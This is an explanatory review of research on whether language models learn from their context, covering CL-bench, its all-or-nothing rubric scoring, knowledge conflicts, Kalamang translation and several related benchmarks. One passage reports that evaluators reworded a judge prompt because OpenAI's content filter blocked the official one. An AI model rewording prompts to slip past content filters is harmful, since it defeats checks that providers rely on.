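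A further check raises doubts about how much the pairs taught. De Wynter gave GPT-4o examples that all had the same label, so it could not learn from them what separates the two classes. With examples alone, its accuracy averaged 48% over the eight yes-or-no tasks, compared with 47% when the examples included both labels. These averages include answers in the wrong format and results from prompts with very few examples, so they don't rule out learning on individual tasks.

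Accuracy also fell as the test data became less like the examples. It fell about three times as steeply with chain-of-thought prompts, in which the examples include worked reasoning, as with examples alone. De Wynter takes this as evidence that the models rely on regularities in the particular examples rather than the full rule. But in the reversal task, the average input also grew from 86 to 567 characters, and this added difficulty could explain some of the decline. De Wynter also describes automatically optimised prompts as brittle, but accuracy fell no more steeply with them than with ordinary descriptions.

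A finite automaton, a simple machine that reads its input once and has a fixed number of internal states, can solve both pattern matching and the maze task. Yet the models' best averages on the two tasks differed by 31 points. De Wynter sees this as a sign that context learning doesn't generalise well across tasks. But two problems that a finite automaton can solve aren't necessarily equally hard for a language model, and the maze problems were much longer, averaging 429 characters compared with 40 for the pattern-matching strings.

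The simple classifiers beat the models' best average on three of the five tasks where de Wynter compared them. This is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the classifiers trained on 2,000 labelled items, at least 20 times as many as any prompt contained, and the best single language model still beat them on every task except parity.

The experiments are good evidence that these four models learned some rules unreliably, but much weaker evidence of a limit on all language models. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and de Wynter did not test reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. De Wynter expects reasoning models to do better, but to have similar trouble with changed test data and more complex tasks.

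### What counts as learning?

Some of the disagreement is about what "learning" means. Min and colleagues point out that their models didn't learn new tasks if learning means capturing which inputs go with which labels, but did if it includes adapting to the format and the range of possible answers, and so making better predictions.

Kossen and colleagues set a stricter standard, in which an ideal learner uses the labels, can learn any labelling rule with enough data, and gives equal weight to all the examples. The models they tested met only the first condition. De Wynter requires accuracy even when the test data change, and notes that some psychological theories also require the learner to retain what it has learned. Context learning is designed to leave the weights fixed, so it does not meet this last requirement.

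These definitions and the contrast between teaching and pointing matter less if we ask how much information the model had to get from the examples. *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?* (2024) sets out three possibilities: a model might only select from tasks seen in pretraining, it might learn some entirely new ones, or it might combine familiar operations into tasks it has never seen. Hahn and Goyal (2023) favour the third in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, arguing that models recombine operations that occur in natural text.

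This matters for artificial tasks such as de Wynter's. Unfamiliar symbols stop a model from recalling an answer, but it can still use familiar operations. A model can solve parity by counting and then checking whether the total is even, and it may have learned both steps in pretraining.

Combining known parts can still require a lot of learning. If a model knows 100 operations, it can form a million different chains of three. Picking out one of them takes about 20 bits, and a yes-or-no label supplies at most one bit, so the model would need at least 20 examples. By contrast, working out whether 0 means "positive" takes only one example. People also build new skills out of old ones, so a model can reasonably be said to have learned something even if it already knew the parts.

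### Tasks that cannot have been in training

In recent experiments, more of the task is new to the model. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, placed ordinary, unrelated words at random on a grid that the model never saw. The prompt listed the words visited on a long random walk, so each word was next to the previous one on the grid. The model could work out the layout only from this sequence.

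Four open models, with between 4 and 27 billion weights, inferred something about the grid. As the walk went on, their hidden states for words that were neighbours on the grid became more alike. The models could also reliably continue the walk when they did so immediately. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message and they had to continue it in their reply, although their hidden states reflected the grid just as well.

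Lepori and colleagues then added examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two places below it. On a four-by-four grid, the models were right about 40% of the time. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some exceeded 75%. So these models could often learn the rule, and they had picked up the layout, but had trouble using the two together. Closed reasoning models had some success but were not reliable either. A wrong answer can therefore mean that a model has learned something from its context but can't apply it.

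*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that a model can learn from its context without a known task to point to. It presents PFLM, a transformer trained only on artificial sequences from randomly generated sources, so it had no stored knowledge of the real world. With its weights fixed, PFLM predicted Wikipedia text in six languages increasingly well as the context grew, up to a million bytes, or roughly 200,000 English words. It also learned to count and to do approximate addition from sequences in its context.

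PFLM's training data contained no English, so it must have learned English words and spelling from the context. It still predicted Wikipedia less well than ordinary language models do, and its developers had designed its training for this kind of learning. Ordinary language models are trained on text about almost everything, so the nearest equivalent for them is a context with invented content, such as those in CL-bench.

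## Can models learn new knowledge from a document?

Language models can learn new knowledge from a document, but they often leave part of it out when they answer. The main evidence is CL-bench, a benchmark that Dou and colleagues released in February 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 solved 0.9% of a sample of the benchmark's tasks without the documents and 23.7% of all the tasks with them. An answer that misses a single requirement counts as a failure, so the failure rate overstates how poorly the model did.

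### What CL-bench contains

CL-bench has 500 contexts, including manuals, research papers, transcripts, code and tables of measurements. Experts in each field prepared the contexts and wrote 1,899 tasks and 31,607 rubrics, which are yes-or-no criteria for checking answers. Each context, with its tasks and rubrics, took about 20 hours to prepare. In about half of the tasks, the model has to build on the solutions to earlier tasks about the same context.

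The contexts fall into four categories:

| Category | What a context might contain | Contexts | Tasks | Average input, in tokens |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Domain knowledge reasoning | The legal system of an invented country | 190 | 663 | 8,300 |
| Rule system application | The rules of a new game or programming language | 140 | 566 | 12,200 |
| Procedural task execution | A product manual or a workflow | 100 | 471 | 8,500 |
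| Empirical discovery and simulation | Experimental data or a simulated environment | 70 | 199 | 16,700 |

The experts used three methods to keep the knowledge new to the models. They invented some of it, such as a programming language with its own syntax. They altered real material, such as historical events or scientific definitions. They also chose real material that was too obscure or too recent for models to have seen much of it in training, such as the manual for a newly released product.

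GPT-5.1 scored 0.9% on a random sample of 1,000 tasks without the contexts, which suggests that these methods worked. A complete answer nearly always needs something from the context. But this doesn't show that everything in the context was new to the model, because a model that already knows nine of the ten facts an answer needs will still fail without the context. The share of individual rubrics that the model could meet without the context would better measure how much it already knew.

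### A drone delivery

In one task, the context is the documentation for software that controls a fleet of delivery drones, including its functions for navigation, payloads and safety. The model has to turn users' requests into code-like steps. Its instructions require it to refuse unsafe requests and offer a safe alternative that uses only documented functions.

The user wants drone D-998 to make an urgent delivery of hazardous material to Sector 4 in gusting wind. The user demands that the model skip the safety checks by calling `force_launch_override()`, a function that does not exist.

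Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use this function because it was not in the documentation. But its alternative left out `Safety_request_airspace()`, which the documentation requires, and did not fill in the drone's number or the destination. The answer met only two of the four rubrics, so it scored zero.

Only the airspace omission is clearly a failure to learn from the documentation. The user's request doesn't mention airspace, so the model had to find the rule and notice that it applied. The request did include the drone's number and destination, so a model could omit those even in a task that required no new knowledge.

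### All-or-nothing scoring

A model solves a CL-bench task only if its answer meets every rubric. Let $r_{ij}$ be 1 if the answer to task $i$ meets rubric $j$, and 0 if it does not. With $N$ tasks and $n_i$ rubrics for task $i$, the solving rate is

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{n_i} r_{ij}.$$

A single zero makes the whole product zero. Tasks have 16.6 rubrics on average, so even a good model can get a low score. If a model had a 90% chance of meeting each rubric, and these chances were independent, it would solve about

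$$0.9^{16.6} \approx 17\%$$

of tasks. To solve half of them, it would need a 96% chance on each rubric.

In practice the rubrics are not independent. If a model applies the wrong law to a dispute, it may get the verdict, the reasoning and the remedy wrong. Some tasks are also easier than others, so a model may meet every rubric on one and few on another. If a model met all the rubrics on 90% of tasks and none on the rest, it would meet about 90% of rubrics, as in the example above, but solve 90% of tasks instead of 17%.

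Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5.1, with a medium amount of reasoning, met 76% of the rubrics and solved 22.6% of the tasks. If the rubrics were independent, the model would have only about a 1% chance of solving a task of average length. Only tasks with about five rubrics or fewer would give it a 23% chance or better. The model's failures must therefore have been concentrated in some tasks.

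Zhong and colleagues describe most of the failures as near misses, but their figures only partly support this. GPT-5.1 failed 281 tasks by exactly one rubric, about a fifth of its failures. Counting those tasks as solved would raise its score to about 37%. However, the average across tasks implies that its failed answers met only about 64% of their rubrics. A typical failed answer therefore missed more than one rubric, although the strict scoring does hide a lot of partial success.

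### The first results

Dou and colleagues tested ten models, running each task three times. On average, the models solved 17.2% of tasks. The table gives each model's solving rate, overall and on empirical discovery and simulation, and the share of its failures that involved each of three kinds of error. The shares add up to more than 100% because one answer can contain more than one kind of error.

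| Model | All tasks | Discovery and simulation | Ignored context | Misused context | Format error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7% | 18.1% | 55.3% | 61.5% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1% | 15.1% | 56.0% | 66.0% | 40.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1% | 11.7% | 59.3% | 65.4% | 33.9% |
| o3 | 17.8% | 13.7% | 59.7% | 65.1% | 33.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 17.6% | 12.6% | 58.8% | 65.8% | 36.0% |
| HY 2.0 | 17.2% | 8.9% | 60.3% | 65.6% | 35.0% |
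| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8% | 10.1% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 34.1% |
| Qwen 3 Max | 14.1% | 9.0% | 65.1% | 64.3% | 39.6% |
| Doubao 1.6 | 13.4% | 9.4% | 66.3% | 63.0% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2% | 8.0% | 66.1% | 60.0% | 38.4% |

The models solved about 12% of the discovery and simulation tasks, compared with 17–19% in each of the other categories. Dou and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of working out a law from data rather than applying one given in the context. The results within the category don't fit this explanation well. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks with experimental data, which is above its overall score, but only 16.8% of those with observational data, and most models scored below 11% in simulated environments. This category also has the longest contexts, so inferring laws may not be the main difficulty.

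How a model has to use its knowledge can matter more than the subject of the task. Each of the ten models solved more than 29% of tasks that involved looking up and applying regulations. They did much worse at giving legal advice, which requires weighing evidence and deciding which principles apply. For Qwen 3 Max, the gap was more than 25 percentage points.

The newer GPT-5.2 scored 5.6 points lower than GPT-5.1. Dou and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 often lost track of chains of cause and effect in long contexts and broke rules stated in the context.

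The error counts suggest that weaker models fail more often by ignoring relevant parts of the context. The three lowest-scoring models did so in about 65% of their failures, compared with about 55% for the two best. Misuse of the context accounted for about the same share of failures in all of these models, but the better models failed less often, so they misused the context in fewer answers overall.

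### Requirements the question doesn't mention

Many failures come from breaking rules about what a valid answer must include or do, which Zhong and colleagues call local specifications. In one of their examples, a user asks the model to log anomalies in a stream of events, and the context requires the exact flag `Sequence_Gap_Warning` whenever the stream skips a reserved event number. If the model detects the missing number but omits the flag, its answer is invalid even though it has the facts right.

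Zhong and colleagues sorted the rubrics by whether they test facts or specifications. They used two classifiers, GPT-5.1 and a rule-based program, and accepted a label only when both agreed. By this method, 55.4% of rubrics test specifications, 22.6% test facts, and the rest are ambiguous. Three human annotators checked 300 rubrics and agreed with more than 90% of the unambiguous labels.

About 77% of the specifications can't be inferred from the user's question, but 95.5% can be traced to the context. A model that searches the context only for the answer can easily miss them, as Gemini 3 Pro missed the airspace rule.

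Specifications cause so many failures largely because there are so many of them, not because they are unusually hard for the model. GPT-5.1's pass rates on the eight kinds of specification that Zhong and colleagues distinguish average about 77%, weighted by the number of rubrics, almost the same as its pass rate on all rubrics. It did worse on some kinds, such as complete coverage (65.9%) and correct order (68.4%).

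When Zhong and colleagues asked the model to list a task's specifications before answering, its lists covered 94.4% of those in the rubrics. The model can apparently find most of the rules, but it doesn't reliably follow them in its answers. Similarly, Lepori and colleagues found that models had picked up the layout of words on a grid but had trouble using it. The 94.4% may somewhat overstate the model's ability to find the rules, since a longer list covers more rubrics and the measure doesn't penalize unnecessary items.

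### When stored knowledge overrides the document

A model may also fail because the document contradicts what it learned in training. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) tested when this happens. They first identified what each model had learned, counting an answer only if the model gave it to several versions of a question and rejected the alternative. They then gave the model passages that agreed with that answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly.

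For example, a model might have learned in training that debris from an asteroid impact carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. A passage could contradict this plausibly, by attributing the grooves to the gravity of Mars, or implausibly, by attributing them to a dance party.

When the models only had to copy a sentence from the passage, it made little difference whether the passage contradicted their beliefs. When they had to answer a question using only the passage, all six did worse if it contradicted their beliefs. GPT-5.2 dropped the most, scoring about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with passages that agreed with its beliefs. The other five were open models with between 7 and 14 billion weights, so this is some evidence that a stronger model isn't necessarily better at setting its own knowledge aside.

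The models made the opposite error when Sun and colleagues told them to ignore the passage and answer from memory. GPT-5.2 was right 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with its stored knowledge, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and only 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. So models are more likely to follow a document over their stored knowledge when the document is believable. Stronger instructions changed the scores but not this pattern.

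Explaining why the passage contradicted the model's belief improved answers to questions about the passage but worsened answers from memory. Simply repeating the passage worked about as well as an explanation or better, and interfered less with answers from memory.

In other tests, models followed documents much more closely. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found that four of five models followed a conflicting passage 94–100% of the time when it was the only source and nothing prompted them to recall a different answer. The paper also cites a study by Cheng and colleagues in which even irrelevant text often made models abandon correct answers they had given without it.

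The difference may come partly from the form of the questions. Sun and colleagues mostly used multiple choice, and an option that matches the model's stored answer could cue that answer. They cite earlier work in which models were more likely to keep a wrong stored answer if it appeared anywhere in the context. In ordinary use, a single clear document may therefore override stored knowledge more often than their results suggest.

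No fixed set of attention heads seems to favour the document over the model's stored knowledge. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) identified the four heads that most strongly favoured the context when the conflict was created by replacing one name with another. When the conflicting passage was coherent, two of the four favoured stored knowledge instead. Switching off particular heads is therefore unlikely to make a model follow documents in general.

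In CL-bench, conflicts are most likely where the experts altered real material. They can also arise with invented material, such as a fictional country's contract law that differs from real law. But conflict doesn't explain the drone failure, since a model has no obvious reason to believe the airspace call is unnecessary. The error types don't separate conflict from oversight, so we can't tell from them how many failures conflict causes.

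### Longer contexts and more reasoning

Models solve fewer tasks as the context gets longer. Most models in the first study solved about 25–35% of tasks with contexts below 4,000 tokens and 5–10% with contexts above 32,000. GPT-5.1 did best with the longest contexts, solving 16.2%.

Dou and colleagues also report that Claude Opus 4.5's solving rate was more than 20 points lower on inputs above 120,000 than on inputs below 15,000. These lengths can't be in tokens, because the longest input in CL-bench has 65,000 tokens. They may be in characters. At roughly four characters per token in English, 15,000 and 120,000 characters would be close to the limits of 4,000 and 32,000 tokens. That is only a guess, but the solving rate falls as inputs get longer whichever unit was used.

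The trend doesn't prove that length itself causes the failures, because longer contexts may also contain more complicated rules and come with harder tasks. Adding irrelevant text to short contexts, while keeping the tasks the same, would separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

More reasoning helped a little. GPT-5.1 solved 21.2% of tasks with low reasoning effort and 23.7% with high effort. Kimi K2 gained the most, 5.7 points, while GPT-5.2 gained almost nothing and did worse on some kinds of task. Gains tended to be larger with longer contexts. If models often fail because they never notice a rule, thinking longer about the rules they have noticed won't help much.

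### Scores since February

Scores had risen modestly by September 2026, when *Learning to Learn from Context* listed Tencent's Hy4-preview at 27.6%, Kimi-K3 at 27.0%, Qwen3.8-2.4T at 23.9% and GLM-5.2 at 20.9%. The gap between the top two is too small to rank them, because with 1,899 tasks, chance alone gives each score a standard error of about one point.

Differences between test set-ups add further uncertainty. GPT-5.1 scored 23.7% in the original study, 22.6% in Zhong and colleagues' study and 21.1% in *From Context to Skills* (2026). The September scores were also produced with a judge prompt that differed from the official one only in bracket style, because OpenAI's content filter had blocked the official prompt in bulk. The change probably mattered little.

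The September list has no models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and its only Google model is Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion weights, which scored 15.4%. The three companies' models in the original study, such as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, are now well behind their best. Newer models from all three have made very large gains on ARC-AGI-3, where they must learn the rules of unfamiliar games. So 27.6% is a poor guide to what today's strongest models can learn from a document.

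It may not even be a good guide to Tencent's current model. Tencent's *Hy4 Preview* describes the 770-billion-weight model as an early version, and the company released the full Hy4 in November, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models*. The Chinese technology outlet 快科技 reports in *千问、腾讯混元与Kimi并列第一，中文大模型最新榜单公布* (2026) that the full model scored 88.86 for very long contexts on SuperCLUE, a Chinese test of general ability. That was 41 points higher than the preview, and the full model also scored 19 points higher for following precise instructions. Both skills should help on CL-bench, but a gain on SuperCLUE doesn't translate directly into a gain on CL-bench.

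Tencent also helped create CL-bench, so its own model's top place calls for some caution. Dou and colleagues note that they finished the benchmark's data after Tencent released its HY 2.0 models, which rules out a leak to those models but not to Hy4. The tasks and rubrics are also public in the *CL-bench* repository, so any newer model could have been trained on them, even unintentionally.

To appear on the official CL-bench leaderboard, developers grade their own model's answers with the benchmark's software and submit the results, which the CL-bench team verifies. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, takes its CL-bench figures from this leaderboard, so those figures are not an independent check.

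### Does the score measure learning?

At least a third of every model's failures include format errors, which suggests that CL-bench partly tests whether models follow instructions. Dou and colleagues reply that instructions are one kind of knowledge a model must take from its context, and that following them is necessary but not sufficient for context learning. The breakdown of specifications partly supports them, since structured formats, exact wording and tone together make up only about 14%, while checks and unusual cases make up 43%. The airspace call in the drone task, for example, matters for more than presentation.

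But models fail some tasks for reasons that have little to do with new knowledge. In one, the context lists the positions of an electron spiralling through a magnetic field, and the user asks for the angle at which it entered. GPT-5.2 calculated the angle correctly but failed because it did not justify its assumption about the direction of the field or state the units of the positions. A scientist might reasonably want both, but the model had extracted the answer from the data. The solving rate measures how often a model produces a complete and valid answer, so it understates how often the model learns something from the context.

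Another objection is that a language model, GPT-5.1, grades the answers, including its own. Dou and colleagues compared its judgments with those of Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen 3 Max and found more than 90% agreement. Human annotators also checked its grading of 100 answers and found it more than 90% accurate. These checks showed no sign that GPT-5.1 favours its own answers.

Agreement of 90% is limited evidence that the judge is reliable. If the figure refers to whole tasks, a judge that marked every answer as failing would still agree with GPT-5.1 more than 80% of the time, because most answers fail. If it refers to individual rubrics, small errors add up over a task. A judge that wrongly rejected 1% of satisfied rubrics, independently of one another, would fail a perfect answer to a task with an average number of rubrics about 15% of the time.

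A judge model's own knowledge can also interfere with its grading. Sun and colleagues compared GPT-4o's grading with that of human annotators on 50 examples, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Kappa was 0.79 between GPT-4o and a human and 0.90 between humans. In one example, a passage recommended treating toothache with sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o rejected an answer that repeated this advice, although the task was to judge the answer by the passage. CL-bench reduces this risk because its rubrics usually state what the answer should contain. But its judge doesn't see the context, so it can't correct a rubric that is vague or wrong.

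CL-bench also contains some knowledge that isn't new. One rubric asks for the production budget of a Star Wars film, which a model might know from training, and *Learning to Learn from Context* estimates in an unofficial audit that 55% of the contexts are unmodified public documents. But the score without the contexts is only 0.9%, so whatever models remember of these documents is almost never enough for a complete answer. It could still help them understand a context once they have it, so tasks with invented content are better evidence of learning.

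Dou and colleagues call context learning an ability that humans naturally possess, but they did not test how many of these tasks people can solve. They explain that the experts who wrote the material would have an unfair advantage, while other people may lack the background to follow it. They suggest giving newcomers to a field a fixed time to study each context. Until someone does this, we can't tell how far the models are behind people. Even a careful person would probably miss a requirement occasionally, especially on the task with 114 rubrics.

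## How do models fare with other kinds of context?

With other kinds of context, models readily pick up words and facts they can reuse directly, but they have more trouble with general rules and with trends spread across many records. Researchers have tested this using a grammar book for a rare language, chats and personal records, images, and a model's own earlier attempts at a task.

### A language from one grammar book

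The Kalamang language has almost no text online apart from one grammar book, so models learn little or nothing of it in pretraining. Tanzer and colleagues (2023) used it for a test called Machine Translation from One Book. A model receives the grammar book, which is about 500 pages long, and has to translate 50 short sentences in each direction between English and Kalamang. Google later gave the whole book to Gemini 1.5 and reported that the model translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) reports that this person was not fluent and also rated the translations, including their own.

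A grammar contains explanations and translated example sentences. Aycock and colleagues separated the two and gave them to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller version of the model. They scored its translations with chrF++, which measures the overlap in words and short strings of letters with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What the prompt contained | Approximate length, in words | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
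|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing about Kalamang | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| A word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| The book's explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| The book's examples | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples take up less than a fifth of the book, but worked as well as the whole book for translating into English. For translating into Kalamang, they scored 3.6 points lower than the whole book, but the gap shrank to 0.7 when Aycock and colleagues laid out the same examples more clearly, with a word-by-word gloss. They attribute the remaining gap to vocabulary. Across their prompts, scores were higher when the prompt contained a larger share of the words in the test sentences.

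The explanations alone doubled the translation score in both directions. But a word list about a ninth as long did at least as well, so the gain may have come mostly from the Kalamang words quoted in the explanations. For Guarani, which Gemini could already translate to some extent, the whole book lowered the English-to-Guarani score from 26.6 to 22.2, while the examples alone lowered it only to 25.8.

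Later studies of other languages mostly agree. In *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a study of Manchu, detailed grammar excerpts improved translation only slightly. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for Kanuri, but cautions that this type of score is a poor way to tell why a translation failed.

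Models may still be able to learn grammar from a description. Linguists wrote the Kalamang book for other linguists, not for learners, and a model has to find the relevant rule before it can apply it. *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026) cites evidence that models have trouble with both steps. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026) describes earlier work in which rules improved translation after researchers rewrote them in a structured form. Aycock and colleagues also found that adding a list of grammatical features, such as word order, to the examples helped Gemini tell real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones.

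Training can improve the results too. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights to translate languages other than Kalamang using reference material. Its English-to-Kalamang score rose from 26 to 35 on chrF, a metric similar to chrF++. The prompts combined dictionary entries, sentence pairs and grammar passages, so the gain doesn't show that the model got better at using the grammar specifically.

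### Chats, notes and activity records

*CL-bench Life* (2026), a companion to CL-bench from Tencent and Fudan University, tests models on material from everyday life, which is less organised than a grammar book. It has 405 tasks, each with its own context, and 5,348 rubrics. A third of the contexts are conversations, a third are scattered notes and revisions, and a third are records of activity, such as game logs and fitness data. In one task, the model reads workout logs from before and after an injury and has to work out which muscle groups the injury affected most and whether the person is recovering or has stopped improving.

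As in CL-bench, an answer must meet every rubric to count. In April 2026, GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 19.3%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 17.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 16.9%. Ten models averaged 13.8%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released much stronger models since, so these scores are a poor guide to how well the best current models would do.

The best score on *CL-bench Life* was 4.4 points lower than on *CL-bench*, and the average was 3.4 points lower. The difference in difficulty is probably larger than the difference in scores, because most of the models tested on *CL-bench Life* were newer and its tasks had fewer rubrics (13.2 on average instead of 16.6). DeepSeek V3.2, which was tested on both, scored 13.2% on *CL-bench* and 9.5% on *CL-bench Life*.

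The models also made different mistakes. On CL-bench, GPT-5.1 ignored relevant context in 55% of its failures and misused context in 62%. For GPT-5.4 on *CL-bench Life*, the figures were 36% and 80%. Everyday records often leave it unclear who someone is, or which of two conflicting messages still holds, so a model can misinterpret them even when it overlooks nothing. In one task about a work chat, Gemini 3.1 Pro treated Alice as the person in charge because she had created the channel and set its rules. Clara actually made the final decisions, so the model also got wrong who reported to whom.

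But the models did best on conversations among several people, so confusion of this kind can't be the main reason for the low scores. The ten models solved 22% of those tasks on average, compared with 6.5% of tasks about people's records of their own fitness, health or learning. Such records are often more orderly than a group chat, but the answer depends on a gradual trend that no single entry shows. The models solved 20% of the tasks about game logs, which also require combining many entries, so that requirement alone doesn't explain the difficulty. With only 45 tasks of each type, smaller differences between types may be due to chance.

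Context length doesn't explain the scores well. GPT-5.4 did best on the longest contexts, solving 23.1% of tasks with more than 32,000 tokens. Many of its failures were partial, since it met at least 60% of the rubrics on about 77% of tasks. For example, given four months of bank statements, it identified convenience stores as the largest recurring drain on the person's money, but got the monthly totals wrong and misclassified cash withdrawals.

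The annotators wrote tasks to challenge frontier models, so part of the gap with CL-bench may be due to their choice of tasks. Giving models the same facts in tidy and untidy form would better test how much the disorder matters.

### Figures, maps and tables

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CLBench-V*, extended the idea of context learning to images. Their benchmark has 3,443 questions at three levels:

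- **Grounding:** The model finds and combines evidence, for example by planning a route on a subway map.
- **Applying new information:** The model uses new facts with a method it already knows. In one dataset, it takes figures from a financial report and calculates the company's return on equity with a standard formula.
- **Learning new knowledge:** The model has to learn a rule or draw a conclusion from the context. In one dataset, it reads a medical paper up to the results section and infers the findings.

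The table shows the preliminary scores of six models.

| Model | Overall | Grounding | Applying information | Learning knowledge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| InternVL3.5-30B | 28.5% | 30.8% | 13.1% | 35.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 19.9% | 17.6% | 25.8% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 19.6% | 18.7% | 28.8% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 28.1% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 18.6% | 15.1% | 29.5% | 19.6% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 18.5% | 18.0% | 22.4% | 16.6% |

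Scores don't fall from left to right, even though Wei and colleagues propose that each level builds on the one before. This is because each level contains different datasets, and some are much harder than others. Five of the six models did better at applying information than at grounding.

InternVL's lead is also doubtful. It comes mainly from two datasets that together make up almost half of the benchmark. On the larger one, a set of multiple-choice questions about scientific figures, InternVL scored 48% and the other five models scored between 9% and 16%. If those questions have six options or fewer, random guessing would beat all five, so their low scores may have more to do with how they wrote their answers than with what they understood.

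The other dataset is the one about medical papers, which supplies most of the score for learning new knowledge. A model's score on a paper is

$$\max\left(0, \frac{N_{\text{hit}} - N_{\text{extra}}}{N_{\text{ref}}}\right),$$

where $N_{\text{hit}}$ counts its correct findings, $N_{\text{extra}}$ its unsupported ones and $N_{\text{ref}}$ those on the reference list. A model that names three of five findings but adds three unsupported ones scores zero, the same as a model that finds nothing. The results section is missing from the context, so the dataset also tests how well a model can predict the outcome of research, which is different from learning it.

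A set of 96 CL-bench tasks, with the tables converted to images, comes closer to testing new knowledge. Four models solved none of them and GPT-5.4 solved one. Qwen3.6-27B solved nine, but it was also the main judge. Scores on this benchmark vary with the judge. When Wei and colleagues had five judges grade two models' answers, the average score ranged from 15.6% to 21.2%.

Wei and colleagues' examples of failures are more informative than their totals. One question asks the model to read a number from the sign headed "Zone Leidseplein", add it to 2011 and look up China's economic growth for that year. The number on the sign is 14, so the year is 2025. The model read 102 from a neighbouring sign and looked for figures for 2113. In another case, a model found the right chart but took the value for the wrong group, answering 33% instead of 18%. When a scientific diagram needed correcting, a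 model rearranged the layout but didn't make the change that the paper's procedure called for. Wei and colleagues did not count how often each kind of error occurs. Context length again made little difference, except when a context was too long for the model to take in at all.

### A model's own experience

The context can also be a record of what the model has already tried. *EvaLearn* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) arranges 648 problems into 182 sequences of seven related problems, such as a series of sliding puzzles. Before each new problem, the model saw the earlier ones, its own solutions and a judge's feedback on them. The researchers compared its accuracy in these sequences with its accuracy when it solved each problem separately.

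Experience improved the scores of five of the nine models, one of them by only 0.1 points, and lowered the scores of the other four. OpenAI's o3-mini rose from 54.3% to 64.8%, while DeepSeek-R1, which started at about the same level, fell from 55.7% to 46.4%. Most models did better on mathematics and classification, but seven did worse at summarising. Feedback was generally more useful than a list of earlier problems with correct answers.

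These comparisons slightly understate the effect of experience, because the model has none when it attempts the first problem in each sequence. They also don't establish why some models got worse. The feedback may have misled them, or the longer prompts may have distracted them. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the similarly named CL-bench, uses longer and more realistic sequences. Its six sequences contain 301 problems in total and cover fixing software, answering questions about a database, monitoring radio signals, estimating patients' survival, forecasting sales and playing poker. Each sequence has a hidden structure that the model can discover only by working through it.

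In the database sequence, the model answers 40 questions about product reviews stored under obscure column names. It may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A wrong answer earns nothing, and a correct answer earns a reward of

$$r = 1 - \frac{\text{queries used}}{15}.$$

As on a learning curve, the gain is a difference. It is the system's reward with experience minus its reward when it starts afresh on the same problem.

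A model might need four queries to answer a question from scratch but only one if it remembers which table holds the prices, which would raise its reward from 0.73 to 0.93. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the model has learned becomes wrong, so it also has to notice when to stop relying on its experience.

To combine results from the six sequences, Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the largest possible gain, as one can with learning curves. They rescale the reward in the same way, but measure every system against GPT-5.4 without experience, so a negative rescaled reward means the system did worse than that baseline.

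### Is keeping the whole history enough?

Asawa and colleagues found that keeping the full history in the context worked better than systems designed to manage memory. The systems they tested include a notepad that the model updates itself; Mem0, which stores short memories and retrieves the most relevant ones; and ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons. They also tested the coding tools Claude Code and Codex, which shorten long conversations automatically. The table gives revised scores from the leaderboard on the *Continual Learning Bench* page of Snorkel AI, a company that helped build the benchmark.

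| Model | How it keeps its experience | Reward | Gain |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 19.6% | 24.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 18.5% | 24.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 13.2% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 14.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 10.4% | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 6.6% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 5.7% | 12.0% |
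| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | 0.3% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full history | −7.6% | 3.6% |

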